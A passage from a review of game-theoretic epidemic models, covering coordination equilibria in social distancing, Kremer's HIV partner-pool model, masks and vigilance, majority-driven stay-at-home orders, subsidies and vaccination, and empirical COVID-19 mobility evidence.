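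Oscillation also changes what protective measures achieve. Suppose better ventilation halves the transmission rate in the example with company worth 5. In the steady equilibrium, healthy people go out more until they are again indifferent between going out and staying home. Infection rises from 4.5% to about 13%, and newborns still expect no more from life than if they never went out. In the best equilibrium with short bursts, the expected lifetime benefit doubles from 5 to 10. Better ventilation therefore has a lasting benefit only if people coordinate, at least for a disease that stays severe enough to keep some people home.

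For more than one equilibrium to exist, company must be valuable, but not too valuable. McAdams and colleagues varied its value while holding *b*₁ = 3, *d* = 12 and *r* = 0.1 fixed. They found no oscillating equilibria when the value was 0 or 30. At 30, nobody would stay home to avoid a disease with a severity of 12.

### Could people really coordinate?

McAdams and colleagues concede that it "seems unrealistic at a global level" for millions of strangers to go out and stay home in unison, but point out that schools, workplaces and small social circles do so routinely. An office where everyone comes in on the same two days each week gives its staff more company for the same number of trips than one where people choose their own days. McAdams and colleagues propose studying such groups within a larger population that settles into a steady state, but they haven't built a model of this.

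The objection applies most strongly to regular oscillation, which requires people to switch together repeatedly and trust one another to keep doing it. A sudden withdrawal requires no agreement, because at the upper threshold everyone is better off at home whatever they expect others to do. A slow return results from a failure to coordinate, so doubts about people's ability to coordinate make it more plausible.

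A more serious objection is that people differ. In the review's example everybody faces the same harm, so they all switch at the same point. Suppose instead that the expected harm of going out varies from person to person, spread evenly between zero and twice the average. Then there is only one equilibrium at each prevalence, and the share of people going out falls steeply instead of jumping. If we ignore the few infected and recovered, everyone goes out up to a prevalence of 5%, half do at 6%, and 17% do at 10%. If a day out were worth 1 however many others were out, 83% would go out at 6% and 50% at 10%, so the value of company still makes the response much stronger, as in Dasaratha's model.

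The coordination problem returns if people are more alike. With harms spread evenly between half and one and a half times the average, everybody going out and everybody staying home are again both equilibria at 5%. Multiple equilibria are therefore more likely in a group of similar people, such as the staff of one office, than in a city with both students and pensioners. Such groups are also better able to coordinate.

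Where there are several equilibria, a public announcement can determine which one occurs, even if it contains no new information about the disease and nobody enforces it. In the review's example, with 5% infected, going out is worthwhile if more than 37.5% of the population is out. If the mayor announces that the town will reopen on Monday and people expect more than that share to come, they will all come. If they expect fewer, no healthy person will come. *Nash SIR* makes a similar point about whole epidemics, whose course can depend on what people believe about what others believe. McAdams therefore counts a political leader's statements among the interventions that can change an epidemic, alongside stay-at-home orders and faster vaccine development.

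The effect of an announcement depends on prevalence. In the example, a call to reopen fails if 12% of residents are infected, because people would rather stay home even if the town were full, and a call to stay home fails if 1% are infected. The announcement also has to be public, because residents who got the same advice in private letters would have no reason to think that others had received it.

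The equilibrium that healthy people prefer on a given day may not be the one they would choose for the epidemic as a whole, so it isn't necessarily the one a leader should try to bring about. When 5% are infected, healthy people are better off that day if they all go out, since each gains 0.5 after allowing for the risk. But going out together also causes new infections, and the newly infected will infect others in the following weeks. If everyone stays home, the healthy lose a day of company, but the number of infected people falls.

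## When the people still going out are likelier to be infected

In the review's example, when healthy people stay home, others lose their company but the risk of going out doesn't change. This is true only if the people still going out don't meet someone else instead. If they do, each healthy person who stays home makes them more likely to meet someone infected, and caution can spread even among people who place no value on company.

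### A walk and a basketball game

McAdams illustrates the difference with a walk in the park and a game of pickup basketball, where whoever turns up forms teams and plays. Suppose that 10% of the population is infected and goes out regardless, that nobody has recovered yet, and that each person has ten close contacts when everyone is out. On average, one of the ten is infected. If half of the healthy 90% then stay home, 55% of the population (10% + 45%) is still out, and about 18% of those people (10/55) are infected.

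A walker now passes 5.5 people instead of ten, but one of them is still infected, so the risk is the same as before. A basketball player still has ten contacts, and 1.8 of them are infected instead of one, so the risk has risen by 82%.

When a healthy player stays home, those who still play that day face a higher risk of infection, which gives them more reason to stay home too. Distancing by healthy players is therefore a strategic complement with a negative externality, even if players don't care how many others come. In *Nash SIR*, distancing begins to help others once infection is common enough. Here, a healthy player's distancing never helps the others that same day, however common infection is.

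Distancing by healthy players also does little to slow the epidemic. When half of the healthy players stay home, new infections fall by only 9%, compared with 50% when half of the healthy walkers do, because each remaining healthy player runs a much higher risk. If only 1% of the population were infected, the drop would be 1%. Infected players still have as many contacts as before, nearly all with healthy people, so a player who avoids infection by staying home mostly shifts it to someone else.

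Suppose a game is worth 3 to a healthy person, and playing only with infected people would cause an expected harm of 10. At a prevalence of 10%, the expected harm is 1 if everyone turns up, so everyone wants to play. If no other healthy person turns up, the expected harm is 10, so no healthy person wants to play. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the tipping point between them is where about 74% of healthy people stay home.

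When 1% of people are infected, a healthy person prefers to stay home only if almost 98% of healthy people do. Everyone staying home is still an equilibrium, but a town is unlikely to end up there by accident. At a prevalence of 20%, the threshold falls to 42%, and above 30% healthy people stay home whatever the others do.

### Kremer's model of HIV

The idea that absent people are replaced comes from research on AIDS. In the model in Kremer's *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS* (1996), people choose how many partners to have and are randomly matched with that many. Anyone who looks for a partner finds one, but who that partner is depends on who else is looking.

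McAdams compares this with the standard assumption in a population where half the people are highly active and the other half have halved their activity. If nobody had cut back, everyone would have six encounters with each type.

| | Standard assumption | Kremer's assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly active person meets | 6 highly active, 3 less active | 8 highly active, 4 less active |
| Less active person meets | 3 highly active, 1.5 less active | 4 highly active, 2 less active |

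In Kremer's model, highly active people seek twice as many encounters as the others, so they make up two thirds of the pool. The less active have halved their activity, but this has reduced their encounters with highly active people by only a third. It has also made highly active people meet one another eight times instead of six.

If everybody cut back by the same proportion, the mix of people still going out would stay the same. But Kremer argues that as the risk of HIV rises, people with few partners become more careful, while people with many may become fatalistic and cut back only slightly, or even become more active.

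Fatalism can be reasonable because of how risks add up. Suppose each partner brings a 5% chance of infection. For someone who already has one partner a year, a second raises the chance of infection that year by 4.8 percentage points. Someone with 30 partners will probably be infected anyway, so one more adds only 1.1 points. If the risk per partner doubles to 10%, the second partner adds 9 points, but the 31st adds only 0.4. The higher risk therefore gives the person with one partner more reason to avoid another, but gives the person with 30 less.

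Suppose 80 people each look for two partners a year and 5% of them are infected, while 20 people each look for twelve and 30% of them are infected. The chance that a partner is infected is then 20%. If the 80 halve their activity and the 20 do not change theirs, the chance rises to about 24%, which gives the 80 a reason to cut back further. If the 80 withdraw completely, it reaches 30%.

Kremer concludes that this feedback can create several steady states. In one, cautious people stay in the pool and keep it fairly safe. In another, the pool is dangerous enough that cautious people have left, and their absence is part of the reason it is dangerous. The feedback depends on cautious people drawing their partners from the same pool as everyone else, so it is weaker if they mostly choose one another.

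According to Kremer, early public health efforts may help a society reach one of the better steady states. An earlier version of his paper, *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of the AIDS Epidemic*, says only that the timing of such efforts may affect how common HIV is in the long run.

The feedback also makes it hard to predict a policy's effect from a small trial. A trial that persuades a hundred people to have fewer partners barely changes the pool, but a national campaign may change it noticeably. *An Equilibrium Model of the African HIV/AIDS Epidemic* analyses Malawi, where 11% of the population had HIV, using a model in which people know the risks when they choose between sexual practices. It suggests that a policy's success depends on changes in behaviour and on effects across the whole population that small field experiments typically miss.

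### How contacts depend on the number of people out

Walks and basketball games are two cases of a more general relation, which economists call the contact function. Let *A* be the share of the population that is out, and *K*(*A*) the number of contacts each of them has. If infected people always go out, a share *I*/*A* of those contacts is with infected people, so a healthy person who goes out has

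$$K(A)\cdot\frac{I}{A} = \frac{K(A)}{A}\cdot I$$

contacts with infected people. Other healthy people's choices affect this number only through *K*(*A*)/*A*, the contact ratio.

*A mathematical analysis of public avoidance behavior during epidemics using game theory* (Chen, 2012) shows that the equilibria depend on whether this ratio rises or falls as more people go out. The table applies this result to the earlier example, in which half of the healthy stay home and *A* falls from 100% to 55%. The settings are only illustrations.

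| When fewer people are out, contacts per person… | Possible setting | Contacts, of which infected | Equilibria | Avoidance in equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fall more than in proportion (here with the square of *A*) | Shop where people can keep apart when it is quiet | 3.0, of which 0.55 | One | Too little |
| fall in proportion | Walk in the park | 5.5, of which 1 | One | Socially optimal |
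| fall less than in proportion (here with the square root of *A*) | Bar where people talk to a few of those present | 7.4, of which 1.35 | Can be several | Too much |
| stay the same | Pickup basketball | 10, of which 1.8 | Can be several | Too much |

In the shop, each extra customer makes it harder for everyone to keep their distance. Customers ignore this effect on others, so too many go out. In the park, a healthy walker doesn't change anyone else's risk that day, so what is best for the walker is also best for the group. Olson and Reluga found a similar match between equilibrium and the best policy over a whole epidemic when infection is permanent.

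A healthy person who goes to the bar or the basketball court makes it safer for others but isn't rewarded for that, so too few go. Chen finds that welfare, measured by that day's payoffs, would rise if more healthy people went, although new infections would also rise slightly.

If there are several equilibria, the severity of the epidemic depends on which one people play, as Chen pointed out in a 2011 talk, *Equilibrium, Efficiency, and Epidemics in a Game-Theoretic Model of Public Avoidance*. McAdams and colleagues trace these equilibria to "crowding in transmission": when many people are already out, another one adds few contacts. So caution can spread even if the people who stay home are not completely replaced, as long as contacts fall more slowly than the number of people out.

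### Masks do not change who meets whom

Someone who puts on a mask still plays basketball, so the mix of people on the court stays the same and each contact becomes safer. Other people's masks therefore reduce my reason to wear one, both in the park and on the court.

A line of models that began with *Contagious Matching Games*, which Quercioli and Smith first drafted in 2006, treats precautions like this as a game of "vigilance". In the version by Javadi, Quercioli and Smith (2021), in *Strategically Rational Risk Taking by Age in COVID-19*, a person who spends *v* on vigilance and meets someone who spends *w* reduces the chance of transmission to a fraction *f*(*v*)*f*(*w*) of its normal level, where

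$$f(v) = (1+v)^{-\gamma}$$

Suppose γ is 1 and the expected harm without any vigilance is 8. A person then chooses *v* to minimise

$$v + \frac{8}{(1+v)(1+w)}$$

If nobody else is vigilant, a person's best choice is to spend about 1.8 on vigilance. If the others each spend 1, the best choice is also 1, which is the equilibrium. If they each spend 3, the best choice is only 0.4, because the others have already removed most of the risk.

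Javadi and colleagues looked for this pattern in COVID-19 infections among three age groups in the north-eastern United States. When the virus becomes more common, everyone becomes more vigilant, so each person can rely partly on others' caution. When the disease becomes deadlier for one age group, only that group becomes more vigilant. A person should therefore react more strongly to a 10% rise in their own risk of death than to a 10% rise in prevalence. The estimates fit this prediction, but they are too imprecise to rule out the opposite.

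They count skipping meetings as vigilance, along with wearing a mask. This is accurate if the other person has nobody to meet instead. McAdams makes the same distinction for HIV, where the standard assumption seems reasonable if protection means using a condom, but less so if it means abstaining, because the would-be partner will find someone else.

### Masks and staying home

In the concluding remarks of *Nash SIR*, McAdams considers an extended model in which people choose both how much to avoid others and how vigilant to be when they meet. Vigilance is always a strategic substitute, but avoidance can be a substitute or a complement. More vigilance leads to less avoidance because going out is safer, and more avoidance leads to less vigilance.

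The last effect depends on who stays home. In *Nash SIR*, carriers also go out less, so those who do go out need masks less. In the basketball example, only healthy people stay away, so the remaining players face more risk and need masks more.

Masks can also keep a game going. With 10% infected, the basketball game collapses if more than 74% of healthy people stay home. If masks halve the risk of each contact, it collapses only if more than about 93% do. But masks that halve the risk cannot restart a game that has already collapsed, because a healthy person who came back alone would still face an expected harm of 5 for a game worth 3. To restart it, masks would have to cut the risk by more than 70%.

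Masks can increase infections because they encourage people to go out. Salanié and Treich (2020), in *Public and private incentives for self-protection*, find that the effect depends entirely on how strongly people respond to risk. A mask mandate reduces infections if the elasticity of time spent out is below one, meaning that a 1% fall in the risk of an extra hour out increases time out by less than 1%. Similarly, a price cut raises total spending on a good only if the increase in purchases outweighs the lower price.

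For masks that halve the risk of each meeting, where the number of meetings grows with both people's time out, the results are:

| Elasticity | Change in time spent out | Change in infections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +26% | −21% |
| 1 | +41% | None |
| 2 | +59% | +26% |

A better mask would make the changes larger but would not reverse their direction. More infections don't necessarily make people worse off, since they also value the extra time out. Salanié and Treich find that the case for a mandate is stronger if masks mainly protect others rather than the wearer. They also favour regulating both masks and time spent out, which prevents people from offsetting the protection by going out more. Dartmouth's *Study Uses Game Theory to Rethink Our Pandemic Responses* (2024) describes another model, in which masks and distancing are separate actions that compete for public support.

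### When the effect is strongest

When healthy people who have not yet been infected stay home, the infected share of those still out rises. The proportional rise is largest early in the epidemic, when healthy people make up almost the whole crowd, but the risk is then so small that even doubling it hardly matters to anyone. Later, people who have recovered go out as usual, so the infected share depends less on whether the remaining healthy people stay home. The table shows an SIR epidemic with *R*₀ = 3 in which nobody changes their behaviour until half of the healthy people stay home.

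| Stage | Infected share of population | Infected share of those out if half the healthy stay home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 1% | 2% |
| Growing fast | 10% | 18% |
| Peak | 30% | 36% |
| Late | 13% | 14% |

When people replace the contacts they lose, the pull towards caution is therefore strongest while the epidemic is growing fast and almost gone by the end.

If infected people don't know they're infected and cut back as much as healthy people do, the effect disappears or reverses. Suppose 10% are infected without knowing it, 60% have never been infected and 30% know they have recovered. If the first two groups halve their activity, the infected share of those out falls from 10% to less than 8%. Basketball players then have less reason to stay home when others do, even though the game always fills up.

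The contact assumption should fit the activity, and one epidemic can involve several kinds of activity. Casual sex, pickup sports and appointments with a fully booked hairdresser come close to Kremer's assumption, because someone else takes the place of a person who drops out. Visits to friends don't, because a friend who cancels usually isn't replaced by a stranger. A bus is like the park as long as the timetable stays the same. But if the company loses half its passengers and runs half as many buses, the remaining passengers sit as close together as before. If mainly healthy people stopped travelling, the person in the next seat is then likelier to be infected.

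## Transmission before or after symptoms, and when orders or subsidies help

Some diseases spread mainly before people feel ill, and others mainly afterwards. McAdams and Day (2024), in *The Political Economy of Epidemic Management*, show that this timing determines whether distancing ever changes from harming others to helping them, and whether most people would ever want an order to stay at home or to go out.

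### A leader who follows the majority

The model has the five health states of *Nash SIR*, but sick people can also transmit the disease, and they don't isolate automatically. Infected people without symptoms transmit at rate β_C and sick people at rate β_I. People who haven't yet been sick still know only their chance of being susceptible, *S*/*N*.

Everyone chooses an activity level between *ℓ* and 1, where *ℓ* is the share of contacts that nobody can avoid (1 − α in the notation of *Nash SIR*). If average activity in the population is *A*, a person with activity *a* gets

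$$a\,(b_1 + b_2A)$$

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ correspond to *a*₁ and *a*₂ in *Nash SIR*. The not-yet-sick subtract the expected harm from catching the disease that day. They are short-sighted, so they put the harm of infection at a fixed amount:

$$H = d \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\gamma+\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The expected harm of an infection is the daily harm *d* of being sick, times the chance that an infection leads to sickness, times the average length of the sickness. In the model, nobody considers how today's choices will affect the later course of the epidemic.

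A political leader can leave people free to choose, order them to stay home, or order them to go out, and can give different orders to the not-yet-sick, the sick and those who have recovered from sickness. The leader always does what most people prefer. The not-yet-sick are the majority at first, and the results below hold as long as they remain so. If more than half the population has been sick, those people have nothing left to fear and want everybody to go out, so the leader orders everyone else to go out. This never happens in the paper's numerical examples, because no more than half of infections lead to sickness.

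### Why only one kind of order appears

Suppose a not-yet-sick person is considering a full day out. The other not-yet-sick people, if they are all out, add

$$M = b_2N - X$$

to its value, which is their company less the expected infection harm *X* from those who carry the disease unknowingly. Let *z* be the value of the day apart from them. It consists of the solitary benefit *b*₁ and the company of everyone else, less the harm that the person expects from meeting the sick. Three comparisons then determine what happens:

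| Going out is better than staying home… | if |
| --- | --- |
| for one person, when the other not-yet-sick go out | *z* + *M* > 0 |
| for one person, when the other not-yet-sick stay home | *z* + *ℓM* > 0 |
| for all the not-yet-sick together | *z* + (1 + *ℓ*)*M* > 0 |

*M* has a larger weight in the last row because a meeting takes two people. If everybody stays home, each person makes a share *ℓ* of the usual trips and meets a share *ℓ* of the usual company on each trip, so each person loses more company and avoids more infection than they would by staying home alone.

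If only sick people transmit the disease, *X* is zero and *M* is positive throughout the epidemic. Activity by the not-yet-sick always helps others that day, and distancing is always a strategic complement, so the switch that occurs in *Nash SIR* when *X* passes *a*₂*N* never happens. Danger from the sick can still make *z* negative, so people may well want to stay home. The sum in the last row of the table is then the largest of the three, so if the group as a whole would rather stay home, each member already wants to, and a stay-at-home order would change nothing. But each person may prefer to stay home even when all of them would be better off going out. The leader may therefore order people to go out, but never orders the not-yet-sick to stay home.

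If only people without symptoms transmit, *z* is always positive and *M* can have either sign. While *M* is positive, activity helps others and all three sums are positive, so going out is a dominant strategy and nobody needs an order. Once *M* is negative, the sum for the group is the smallest of the three, so whenever the group prefers to go out, its members do so anyway. The leader therefore never orders the not-yet-sick to go out, but may order them to stay home.

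When people with and without symptoms both transmit, only transmission from those without symptoms affects *M*. A rise in the number of sick people can keep everyone at home without changing whether distancing by one person who is not yet sick helps or harms another.

### The orders in numbers

In the earlier example, *a*₁ = 1, *a*₂ = 2 and α = 0.8, so *ℓ* is 0.2. The thresholds below are this report's own calculations from the three comparisons, for a time when almost nobody has been sick. In the lower half, the harm comes from the few people who are sick, and the calculation ignores their own company.

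| Who transmits | Expected harm from a full day out | What people choose | What the majority prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People without symptoms | Below 2.83 | Everyone goes out | Everyone out |
| | 2.83 to 3 | Everyone goes out | Everyone at home |
| | 3 to 7 | Some distancing | Everyone at home |
| | Above 7 | Everyone stays home | Everyone at home |
| Sick people | Below 1.4 | Everyone goes out | Everyone out |
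| | 1.4 to 3 | Everyone goes out, or everyone stays home | Everyone out |
| | 3 to 3.4 | Everyone stays home | Everyone out |
| | Above 3.4 | Everyone stays home | Everyone at home |

If people without symptoms transmit, most people want a full stay-at-home order once *X* reaches about 2.83, when 1.4% of the population is infected. Voluntary distancing starts slightly later, when *X* reaches 3 and 1.5% are infected. The order remains useful until *X* reaches 7, when everybody would stay home without it.

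At *X* = 4 without an order, people keep half their contacts and do no better than if they stayed home. McAdams points out that the infection meanwhile keeps spreading. An order to stay home makes each of them 0.12 better off that day, because they meet fewer infected people in the contacts they cannot avoid, and it cuts new infections by 84%.

However, a full order can be worse than a partial cut in contacts. At *X* = 2.83, when the majority is just indifferent, each person gets about 0.17 whether everybody goes out or everybody stays home. Each would get 0.3 if everyone kept 60% of their contacts, but the leader in the model cannot order that.

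McAdams and Day write that short-sighted people would never want an order if other people's company had no value. Their formulas support this when only people with symptoms transmit, because *M* is then zero and the three comparisons give the same answer, but not when people without symptoms also transmit. For example, if a day out were worth 3 regardless of how many others were out, the majority would want a stay-at-home order from *X* = 2.5, earlier than before, up to *X* = 15.

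The range from 3 to 3.4, where only an order gets people out, exists because nobody can avoid all contact. Suppose the expected harm from the sick is 3.2. If everybody goes out, each person's payoff is −0.2. If everybody stays home, they still bear a fifth of the risk but have almost no company, and each person's payoff is −0.36. But someone who stays home while the others go out gets −0.04, so without an order everyone stays home. If people could cut their contacts to zero, staying home would be worth the same whatever others did, and this range would disappear.

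### Orders that switch on and off

McAdams and Day follow a whole epidemic in an example where sick people are about 30 times as infectious as people without symptoms. At first, everyone goes out because that is best whatever others do. Later, they go out only because others do. Then people stay home and prefer it that way. After that, the majority wants people to go out, although each person would rather stay in, and the leader orders them to go out part of the time and later all of the time. Finally, people are willing to go out again without orders. The leader never orders people who have not yet been sick to stay home.

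If people without symptoms don't transmit at all, the leader repeatedly forces people to go out and then lets them go home, and infections rise and fall several times in the middle of the same epidemic. McAdams and Day call this "yo-yo dynamics".

While people stay home, fewer of them catch the disease unnoticed, so each has more reason to believe they are still susceptible and has more to lose from going out. This makes staying home more attractive for a while. The number of sick people falls only later, because the newly infected have no symptoms yet. Once it has fallen far enough, the majority wants everyone to go out. The same delay then lets infections build up before people notice more sickness. No intermediate level of activity keeps the majority indifferent for long.

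If only people without symptoms transmit, staying home reduces the danger as soon as it reduces new infections, which makes going out more attractive. The majority can then remain exactly indifferent for a long time, with the leader ordering people to stay home just often enough to keep them that way. In the paper's example, the formulas imply that the orders begin when about 6% of people are infected without symptoms. Without distancing, that share would peak at about 16%.

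The course of the epidemic can also depend on how fast people develop symptoms. In one example where only people with symptoms transmit, the epidemic has a single wave if symptoms develop slowly, two if they develop somewhat faster, and a long period of switching if they develop faster still.

No real leader would change the rules that often. McAdams and Day assume that the leader acts on the majority's slightest preference, and they expect less switching if leaders wait for strong demand for a change. Switching might also be rarer if people gave up their least valuable outings first. The equilibrium at a given moment could then be better for the group than either extreme, in which case the majority would want no order.

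### Two coronaviruses

The SARS virus of 2003 spread mostly from people who were already severely ill, while the virus that causes COVID-19 spreads mostly before symptoms appear, though sick people transmit it too. McAdams and Day note that almost all government measures aimed at people's activity during COVID-19 restricted it rather than encouraging it. In Toronto in 2003, officials isolated the sick and quarantined their contacts but did not tell the general public to stay home. They tried and failed to persuade frightened people to return to normal life.

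This fits the model's two predictions, though it is weak evidence for the voting mechanism. Toronto's officials encouraged people to go out but did not order them to. They also did not need to restrict healthy people, because isolating the sick was enough to contain the outbreak. The result for COVID-19 does not cover the firms that required staff to return to the office later in the pandemic, although employers made that decision, not a majority of staff.

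### Voters who look only at today

A majority that ignores future infections can choose badly, as an example in McAdams and Day shows. In the example, only the sick transmit the disease, and each infected person infects five others if nobody takes precautions. Meeting a sick person brings company worth 3 and, for someone susceptible, an expected harm of 4. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so the majority wants the sick to isolate.

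Now suppose that half the population has been infected and the outbreak has almost died down. Half of those infected never had symptoms, so a third of the people who haven't been sick are immune without knowing it. Their average expected harm from an encounter has therefore fallen to 2.67, less than the value of company, and the majority votes to stop isolating the sick. Under isolation, the sick keep only a third of their contacts, so each infection would have led to less than one more. Without it, each infection leads to 2.5 more, and a second wave follows. The standard formula for the size of an epidemic implies that this wave infects about 45% of the whole population.

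Short-sighted voters may also act too late. Bethune and Korinek estimate that an infection costs society about 3.6 times as much as it costs the person infected. If voters in the example with *a*₁ = 1 and *a*₂ = 2 counted the cost to society, they would want the stay-at-home order when 0.4% of people were infected, not 1.4%. At 0.4%, distancing still harms others that day. The cost estimates assume that the government later contains the disease.

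Even when people distance, the total loss can also be about as large as if nobody had. McAdams and Day vary the severity of a disease that spreads only before symptoms. A more severe disease infects fewer people and has a lower, later peak. Yet the total loss from sickness and lost activity roughly doubles when severity doubles from 1 to 2, and it stays close to proportional to severity over a much wider range. When a disease is so mild that nobody distances, the number of infections does not depend on severity, so the total harm is proportional to severity. If the same proportion holds for severe diseases, people lose about as much as they would have by going out as usual throughout. Distancing prevents infections but prolongs the epidemic, so people have to distance for longer.

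Schnyder and colleagues found a similar offset for very harmful infections, but their model had no intervention. In McAdams and Day's model, a leader intervenes whenever most people want it, and the loss is still no smaller. They have shown this only in one numerical example, and suggest testing it with values that match real diseases.

McAdams and Day assume that voters are short-sighted, and they acknowledge that such voters may demand policies that eventually leave them worse off. If voters looked ahead and the leader could commit to a plan for the whole epidemic, voters would demand the plan best for society. If voters looked ahead but the leader could not commit, the problem might be too complex to solve. McAdams and Day defend their assumption on the grounds that it makes the model tractable and that nobody knows whether real people behave more like short-sighted or far-sighted voters.

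### Taxes, subsidies and announcements

McAdams notes that a planner always wants to tax activity when people gain nothing from each other's company. If they do gain from it, the right policy depends on the sign of *M*.

In the example where people without symptoms transmit, a tax on activity doesn't help while *X* is below 2.5, because the group does best when everyone goes out. When *X* is between 2.5 and 4.5, the group does best with partial distancing, and the ideal tax is 0.5 for a full day out, half of what the outing is worth to someone with no company. This follows from the example's formulas and assumes that the government returns the money to everyone equally. At *X* = 2.83, the tax leads people to keep 60% of their contacts and gives each of them the payoff of 0.3 that a full stay-at-home order cannot. The tax still doesn't account for later infections, and a government would need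 to know *X* to decide when to introduce it.

The case for a tax or an order depends on people having reasons to go out besides company. If the solitary value of going out were zero, people in the example would go out up to *X* = 2 and stay home above it, which is also best for the group. *Contacts, Altruism and Competing Externalities* (Toxvaerd, 2024) models people who may also be infected without symptoms, and finds that they can even expose themselves too little. This happens when contacts are essential, meaning that they bring social or economic benefits as well as a risk of infection. People expose themselves too much when contacts are incidental, meaning that others are only a source of infection.

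If only sick people transmit, it may make sense to pay people who aren't yet sick to go out. At an expected harm of 2, everyone going out and everyone staying home are both equilibria, and each person would gain 1.12 if everyone went out instead of staying home. An announcement may be enough, as with the mayor's reopening in the earlier example. If people don't believe it, the government could pay some of them to go out first. Someone who goes out while everyone else stays home loses 0.48, so a slightly larger payment would persuade them. Once more than 37.5% are out, the others follow without being paid, and the payments can stop.

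At an expected harm of 3.2, an announcement alone would not get people to go out, because each person prefers to stay home even if the others go out. Paying everyone who goes out slightly more than 0.16 would change that, but only if people expect the others to go out too. Someone who expected to be out alone would need 1.44. A small subsidy therefore works only together with an announcement that people believe, and it has to continue as long as the harm stays in this range.

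These payments get healthy people to meet one another while the sick isolate. McAdams and Day point out that if the leader cannot treat the groups differently, the not-yet-sick may support a general lockdown, as the only way to keep the sick at home, or a general order to go out, as the only way to bring other healthy people back. Testing would change these preferences, because people who learned that they were infected without symptoms would have nothing more to fear from going out, while people who learned that they were still susceptible would be keener to have the infected isolated.

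### Subsidies when people can also get vaccinated

A subsidy for distancing can increase infections if it makes people less interested in a vaccine. Avery, Chen and McAdams (2024), in *Steady-State Social Distancing and Vaccination*, study a disease that people can catch again once their immunity wears off. In their model, people know their own health, look ahead, and don't care how many others are out, and infection settles at a single steady level.

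Subsidizing vaccination always increases the number of people vaccinated and lowers infections. Vaccinated people no longer need to distance, and others distance less only because infection has become rarer. Subsidizing distancing makes it less burdensome to stay unvaccinated, so fewer people get vaccinated.

Whether infections then rise or fall depends on how many people the subsidy, which halves the cost of distancing in the example, turns away from the vaccine. If the cost of getting vaccinated varies widely from person to person, few people give up the vaccine, and infections fall. If that cost is nearly the same for everyone, many give up the vaccine at once, and infections rise.

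Avery and colleagues find that rules limiting the activity of unvaccinated people always reduce infections, but can either raise or lower vaccination. In January 2022, for example, France barred the unvaccinated from open-air cafés and long-distance trains. A ban on activities with little risk of transmission works like a fine, so it encourages vaccination. A rule covering only the most dangerous and least valued activities may discourage vaccination, because it makes infection rarer while depriving the unvaccinated of little they value.

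Even without a vaccine or any benefit from other people's company, a subsidy for distancing is not always right. In Avery and colleagues' model, people distance too little if they can catch the disease again as soon as they recover. But in an example loosely based on COVID-19, in which immunity lasts about 1,000 days, people reduce their exposure by 13.1%, while a reduction of 10.4% would minimise the total burden of the disease. People distance too much when immunity lasts more than about 600 days, because they put too little weight on the future immunity they would gain from an infection.

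Garibaldi, Moen and Pissarides (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Optimizing Model of Epidemics*, find that people can be too cautious for a different reason. If people expect no vaccine, they shield themselves hoping that others will catch the disease and create herd immunity, which the paper calls a "rat race to shield". If they expect a vaccine, they shield too little.

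## What observed behaviour shows

The models in the earlier sections all assume that people choose to cut their contacts when infection threatens them. Researchers could check this on a large scale during COVID-19, because mobile phones recorded where people went before, during and after stay-at-home orders. It is much harder to find out whether one person's distancing encourages or discourages another's, since people who live near each other usually face the same danger and hear the same news.

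### Fear and orders

In mid-April 2020, Americans visited shops, restaurants and other businesses about 60% less often than at the start of March. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) measured this with phone records of visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries, and attributed only about 7 of the 60 percentage points to shelter-in-place orders. A simple comparison of visits with and without an order overstates the effect, at about half, because a worsening outbreak both frightens customers and prompts governments to act. The paper therefore compared businesses in the same commuting area that faced different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had an order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never did. Visits fell sharply on both sides of such borders.

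Visits fell further where more people had died of COVID-19, even among places in the same commuting area. If that relation held for the whole country, the rise in deaths would account for about half of the decline, leaving more than a third unexplained by local deaths or orders. Goolsbee and Syverson attribute this remainder to customers' own choices, but it also includes the effects of everything else that changed that spring, such as employers sending their staff home.

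Later data gave almost the same result. According to Goolsbee and Syverson's *Drivers of Economic Decline*, visits rose by about 8% when states lifted their orders in summer 2020, and fell by about 9% when several states brought restrictions back the following winter. Local deaths still kept customers away. In the summer the effect came mostly from recent deaths, which fits a model where people respond to current risk. In the winter the total since the start of the pandemic mattered more, and because that total never falls, it could not by itself bring people back out as infection waned.

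The economists Cronin and Evans also found that people's own choices explain more than 75% of the fall in visits to businesses such as hotels and restaurants, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Self-regulation prime reason for slowed mobility during coronavirus lockdown, experts say*. Government orders played a larger part in essential retail.

A comparison across countries gives nearly the opposite answer. In IZA World of Labor's *Human mobility during the pandemic*, Mendolia, Stavrunova and Yerokhin report that voluntary caution explains at most 14% of the early decline in economic activity, while government measures account for up to 50 percentage points of the fall in mobility. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since they count as voluntary only the decline that follows a country's own reported cases and deaths. This excludes caution that began before the virus reached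 a country, so the estimated effect of government measures taken at the same time may include it.

Goolsbee and Syverson's method can err in the other direction and understate an order's effect. If an order in Illinois also made people in Iowa stay home, visits would fall equally on both sides of the border and the order would seem to have no effect. This could happen because, as *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out, households may take a lockdown as a sign of how severe the outbreak is.

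Voluntary distancing also stopped growing sooner than most models predict. *Systematic literature review on impacts of COVID-19 pandemic* summarises a study by Ghader and colleagues, which found that Americans began to stay home in March 2020 whether or not they were ordered to. The trend levelled off after about two weeks, although cases kept rising. Ghader and colleagues call this "social distancing inertia" and suggest that everyone who could stay home was already doing so. *Nash SIR* allows for this with a limit, α, on the share of meetings a person can avoid. The limit seems to depend on people's jobs. *Characterizing collective physical distancing in the U.S*, which used location data from 5.5 million devices, found that commuting fell more in areas where more people could work from home.

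### A model fitted to influenza

The British government imposed no notable restrictions on contact during the flu seasons of 2012 and 2013, so any distancing then was voluntary. *Endogenous social distancing and its underappreciated impact on the epidemic curve* (Gosak, Kraemer and colleagues, 2021) uses reports from Flusurvey, a website where volunteers record their health and contacts. Healthy participants cut their contacts by 30–35%, and those with flu-like symptoms by 50–55%. Healthy participants normally had 12 to 14 contacts a week, and had about 0.7 fewer for each percentage-point increase in the share of participants with symptoms.

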